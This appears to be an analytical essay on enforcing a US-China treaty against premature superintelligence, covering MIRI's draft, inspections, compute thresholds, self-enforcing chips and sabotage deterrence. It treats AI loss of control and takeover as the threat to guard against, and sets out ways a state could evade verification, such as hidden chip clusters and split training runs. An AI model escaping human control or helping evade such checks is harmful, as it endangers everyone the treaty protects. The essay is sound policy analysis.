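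### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a complete draft treaty. The paper defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

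Developers create an AI model in a training run, during which large numbers of specialised chips adjust the model's internal values. Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some of the leading models of 2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. States would also have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility.

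An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would keep the records and coordinate monitoring. If one member suspected another of a violation, it could send an inquiry, and the other would have five days to respond. The Council could then arbitrate. According to MIRI's *Summary*, if the Council confirmed a violation, it could require more monitoring, restrict the violator's AI work, make it give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

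Article XII lists these protective actions. Members could restrict trade, freeze assets, impose visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a state could carry out a narrow cyber or military attack on a facility developing superintelligence. It would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work stopped. The Council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

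Like the Cyprus treaty, Article XII permits members to respond but, as MIRI summarises it, does not oblige them to. An attack on a country outside the agreement would also raise the same dispute as in Cyprus over whether the UN Charter permits force.

### A veto for the accused

Under Article III, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members". Neither the article nor MIRI's summary of the dispute procedure includes an exception for a member accused of a violation. If a finding of violation counts as a proactive decision, as seems natural, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Japan used its vote this way over Manchuria in October 1931.

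Scher and colleagues modelled their short-notice challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their text clearly requires the Council to approve each one by consensus. China could therefore veto an inspection in China, and the United States could veto one at home, which neither can do under the convention.

If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre and China called the attack disproportionate, the need for consensus would apparently also let the United States block a Council finding against itself. The Council might then condemn neither the original violation nor the attack.

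A veto can also help enforcement if the restriction applies whenever the members disagree. Under Article IV, a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Disagreement therefore stops the run, much as it restored sanctions under the snapback rule for Iran. The approval rule also lets each country impose a small penalty alone. If China hid some chips, the United States could refuse to approve Chinese runs until China declared them. But a state that had decided to leave the agreement could expel the inspectors and start training.

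The Council in MIRI's draft is much better suited to enforcement against countries other than the United States and China, but those countries are also the least able to build superintelligence. If Washington and Beijing both wanted to stop a third state's project, they could agree on a finding quickly and apply enormous pressure. The League of Nations succeeded against Greece in 1925 under similar conditions.

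### What inspectors could miss

Agreements on AI usually focus on chips because chips are easier to count than ideas. Scher and colleagues expect that a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be easy to find from its size and power use, and that one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

Inspectors must find the chips and then learn whether they are running an existing model, which the agreement allows, or training a forbidden one. Scher and colleagues think this at first requires continuing physical access. A data centre may hold military or commercial secrets, so even a government that is complying might refuse. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem in arms control generally.

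Restrictions on research would be even harder to check. Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so the draft also bans research that would make superintelligence easier to build. Governments could interview researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, which makes tracking them seem possible. But they accept that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed.

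Inspections matter because suspicion alone is weak evidence when violations are rare. Suppose that intelligence agencies watch 200 data centres, two of which are training forbidden models. Their methods flag 90% of violators but also 5% of innocent sites. On average, they will flag 1.8 violators and 9.9 innocent sites, so a flagged site has only a 15% chance of being guilty. If an inspection has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the agencies' errors, a flagged site that also fails the inspection has a 77% chance of being guilty.

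Few governments would risk a confrontation with a great power over a 15% chance that it had cheated. Many more might if the chance were 77%, but the draft lets the accused power block the inspection that would raise the estimate. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, though how suspicious depends on how often innocent governments also refuse.

The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a hidden cluster could be in any of 500 buildings, 20 random visits would have a 4% chance of finding it. If an informant narrowed the search to 40 buildings, the chance would rise to 50%. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore help more than raising the limit on inspections.

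### A forbidden run can finish within days

The draft's deadlines are short for diplomacy but not for AI training. If one H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed for a common number format, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore need about 29,000 chip-days.

| H100 chips | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | How easily others could find the site |
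|---:|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably quite easily |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | With difficulty |
| 16 | 5 years | With great difficulty |

These times assume that the chips run without interruption and that ten times as many chips train a model ten times as fast. Large clusters usually lose some speed to breakdowns and communication between chips. But Scher and colleagues assume a less precise number format and better use of each chip, which makes training about two and a half times as fast. At that speed, 10,000 chips would take just over a day, 1,000 would take 12 days and 16 would take two years.

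A run on 10,000 chips would be over before the accused government had to answer the first inquiry. The run on 1,000 chips leaves some time for a response if someone notices it early. Suppose a rival discovers the site on day 10, sends an inquiry, and receives an evasive reply on day 15. The Council then takes a week to agree on an inspection, and the host has 24 hours to open the site, so inspectors arrive on day 23, when the run is about 80% complete. If the rival asked for an inspection immediately, which Article X seems to allow, inspectors would arrive on day 18, when the run is 62% complete. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run would have finished before either date.

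Very small clusters would need years to finish, which gives others time to respond, but they may never be found. The draft sensibly calls for monitoring clusters that can finish quickly and leaving the very slow ones alone. A violator would do best with a cluster between these sizes, perhaps a few hundred to a thousand hidden chips.

The draft's best protection is its deliberately low threshold. Developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, and none was a superintelligence. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁶ operations, a violator would have to run 10,000 chips for more than nine months, or 100,000 for 29 days. A state that caught the violator crossing the threshold would have time to respond before training reached the dangerous level.

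That margin would shrink if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. After four years, a level of ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴, close to the banned threshold. The timing therefore depends on the research ban, which is the part of the agreement that inspectors would find hardest to check.

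A finished model is also hard to take back. Its developer can quickly copy the files to another site, and sanctions or an attack on the data centre would leave those copies in use. Suppose a state gains 40 units of benefit from cheating and punishment does it 60 units of harm. If guarantors stop the training run before it ends, the state also loses its gain, so a 40% chance of punishment is enough to deter it. If they act only after it has the model, the state keeps its gain, and the chance must be 67%.

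The draft also lets a member withdraw after 12 months' notice. During that year the technical body and the Council may take steps to ensure that the departing state cannot pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaties but did not have to give up its shipyards. A government that has decided to build superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips, and if it sat on the Council, it might be able to block an order to do so.

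### A treaty that waits for danger

Most governments do not yet believe that AI is dangerous enough to justify MIRI's restrictions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would restrict development less at first. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

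If a treaty's most painful restrictions applied only when tests revealed a serious problem, governments could sign it without first agreeing on how great the danger is, and companies could continue working. But a model that failed the tests might also be extremely valuable, and its developer's government would be under pressure to question the results. Other guarantees suffer from the same time inconsistency, because a government may no longer want to keep its promise when the time comes to act.

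Enforcement of the treaty would depend on who could order a pause. A national institute might hesitate to stop its own country's leading company. A foreign institute would be more willing, but the company's government could accuse the institute of trying to slow a competitor. If the members agreed beforehand on which test results required a pause, they would have less to argue about, but nobody yet knows which tests reliably predict a loss of control.

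### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

If ministers are unlikely to act after a violation, engineers could try to build the response into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes such a system. A secure processor next to each AI chip would monitor the chip and could stop work that broke agreed rules. A protective casing would disable the chip if someone tampered with it.

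A simpler version is a licence that expires. The chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new digital code, and an agreement could require both the United States and China to approve that code. As with a snapback, disagreement would stop the activity. The licence would have to limit operations as well as days, because 10,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations under a 30-day licence, ten times the draft treaty's limit.

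With such chips, guarantors would not have to decide whether to act after each violation. Governments would make the political decision earlier, when they agreed to install the chips. Each would have to accept that a rival could help switch off computers used by its hospitals, banks and armed forces, perhaps during an unrelated crisis. Suspicion is already high. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and the company denied that there were any.

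The hardware also isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips secure against covert cheating by governments. They think replacing or modifying existing chips might then take another one to two years. Even a secure chip might not withstand a state that had it in a laboratory and no longer cared about being caught, though the violation would then be much harder to deny.

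### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could restrain one another without a treaty. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly disrupting training, then attack power supplies or cooling systems and, if necessary, bomb data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not seek sole control.

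One great advantage of the threat over the draft treaty is that the accused state cannot veto it. A rival also has its own strong reason to act, because it fears the other side will dominate it. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain in advance how they might escalate, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. To stop a rival's AI programme, a state would have to attack first, based on what it believed the rival was about to achieve, and it could not be sure of disabling the whole programme.

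The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect information or an exact red line. Cold War history partly supports them, but uncertainty can also make a frightened government act too soon.

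Sabotage may also do less damage than it seems. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a disrupted run can restart from the last copy. An attack that only delays the violator may leave it no worse off than if it had complied, and Iklé thought such a penalty was too weak to deter cheating. Destroying the chips would set a project back much further, but it would be an open act of war.

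| Proposal | Who decides on a response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China together, or a state acting alone | An accused Council member can probably block a finding |
| Conditional treaty | A network of safety institutes | Pressure to dispute the tests when a pause would hurt most |
| Self-enforcing chips | Governments, when they install or license the chips | Fear that a rival will misuse the controls |
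| Threatened sabotage | Any state able to carry it out | Attacks based on poor evidence, and escalation |

### Would the United States or China believe the threat?

If a small country built a secret data centre, the two great powers could cut off its trade and chip supply at little risk to themselves. Other states would probably leave the task to them, as in the volunteer's dilemma. A violation by one of the two powers would be harder to deal with, because only the other would be strong enough to respond, and both have nuclear weapons.

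Suppose the United States would lose 100 units if China completed a dangerous AI project. It would lose 20 by attacking the Chinese data centre, and another 1,000 if the attack led to a major war. The attack would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a war were below 8%. If the attack only delayed the project and prevented a third of the loss, the chance would have to be below about 1.3%. A government could seldom be that confident about its opponent's reaction. China can make the same calculation, so the threat of an attack is weakest against the countries with the most capable AI projects.

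Sanctions carry less danger of war, but the United States already uses its strongest one, export controls on advanced chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A state that expects punishment even if it complies has less to lose by cheating, as with the American sanctions on Iran after 2018. The United States would have more leverage if it promised to relax these controls under an agreement and to restore them automatically after a violation.

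China could also withhold gallium, germanium and antimony from the United States. It had suspended a ban on exporting them, and the suspension was due to expire in late November (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Each country could therefore harm the other without outside help, but not fast enough to interrupt a training run that lasts days or weeks.

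A violator could also break the agreement in small steps. It might register some chips late, exceed the limit on a run by a tenth or delay an inspector. None of these would seem worth a crisis. It could also divide one large run into a hundred runs on the same model, each just below 10²² operations and so exempt from approval. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which leaves room to argue about whether this is one run or a hundred. Refusing to approve the violator's other runs would be a proportionate response to such steps. Adding up all the training on each model would be better, because it would close the loophole before anyone had to respond.

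If one country cheats, the simplest response is for the other to resume its own training, but this may be a poor threat if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, since a second project would add to the danger. The United States faced a similar difficulty over biological weapons. A government that thinks the danger is small can more easily threaten to resume training, while one that thinks it is great has more reason to threaten sabotage.

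The temptation to cheat depends partly on how long a lead lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If progress is steady, a violator with a six-month lead gains some sales and perhaps a temporary military advantage, which later sanctions could offset. But the lead might grow if AI systems could speed up research on their successors. A developer that advanced twice as fast as its rivals would extend a six-month lead to 18 months in a year, measured by the rivals' rate of progress. Its rivals would therefore have to act early, when the evidence was still weakest.

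### Sceptics of any AI treaty

Adam Thierer argues against global controls on AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), written for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. He says bans and pauses are futile because many countries would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were developing them. He prefers continuous communication between governments, developers and professional bodies. The US-China dialogue is close to what he recommends. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the results of the September summit may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

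The strategist Colin Gray went further in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that the rivalry that makes states want arms control also prevents them from agreeing on limits that matter. By his reasoning, the United States and China could sign a serious AI treaty only if they trusted each other enough not to need one.

The Soviet biological weapons programme supports both men's argument, since it shows how much a government can hide when a treaty has no inspections. But their argument is too sweeping. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they signed the 1987 missile treaty, which included inspections. Gray's paradox also fits AI less well than missiles, because states may want limits on AI to avoid accidents as well as to restrain an enemy. Even two governments that trusted each other completely could fear losing control of their own AI systems.

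Supporters of a treaty reply that chips are an unusually good starting point for inspectors. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A few governments could therefore track new chips and deny them to a violator. These controls work well as prevention but are slow as punishment, because a state that already has 10,000 chips can finish a forbidden run in three days without buying more.

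The concentration of chip supply also favors one side. It gives the United States and its partners power over almost everyone else, but China could not easily use it against an American violation. The concentration may not last either, so the longer governments wait, the less a treaty can rely on controlling supply. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is developing its own, though he thought China was many years behind (TechRadar).

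The other reply is that superintelligence would endanger the state that built it, so each party has its own reason to comply. Suppose a government would gain 100 by building superintelligence first and keeping it under control, and lose 1,000 if it lost control. If it puts the chance of losing control at 5%, cheating has an expected gain of 45, and only the fear of punishment will stop it. At 15%, cheating has an expected loss of 65, so the government would comply even if it could cheat undetected. Cheating breaks even at about 9%.

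A shared danger could therefore largely replace a guarantee, but only if governments believe in the danger and trust each other to hold back. If China thinks the United States is secretly continuing development, complying would not remove the danger and would only forfeit China's chance of winning. Verification then matters less for punishing violations than for reassuring each government that it doesn't need to cheat first.

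Official views of the danger have changed quickly. The Chinese delegates dismissed it in 2024, but two years later their government shared Washington's alarm when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to break into computer systems, according to the Los Angeles Times. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might not keep control of a superintelligence. But Trump said in Shenzhen the same month that the technology was "almost completely good" (VOA). A president who holds that view has little reason to stop an American training run, and would object to a Chinese one mainly because it was Chinese.
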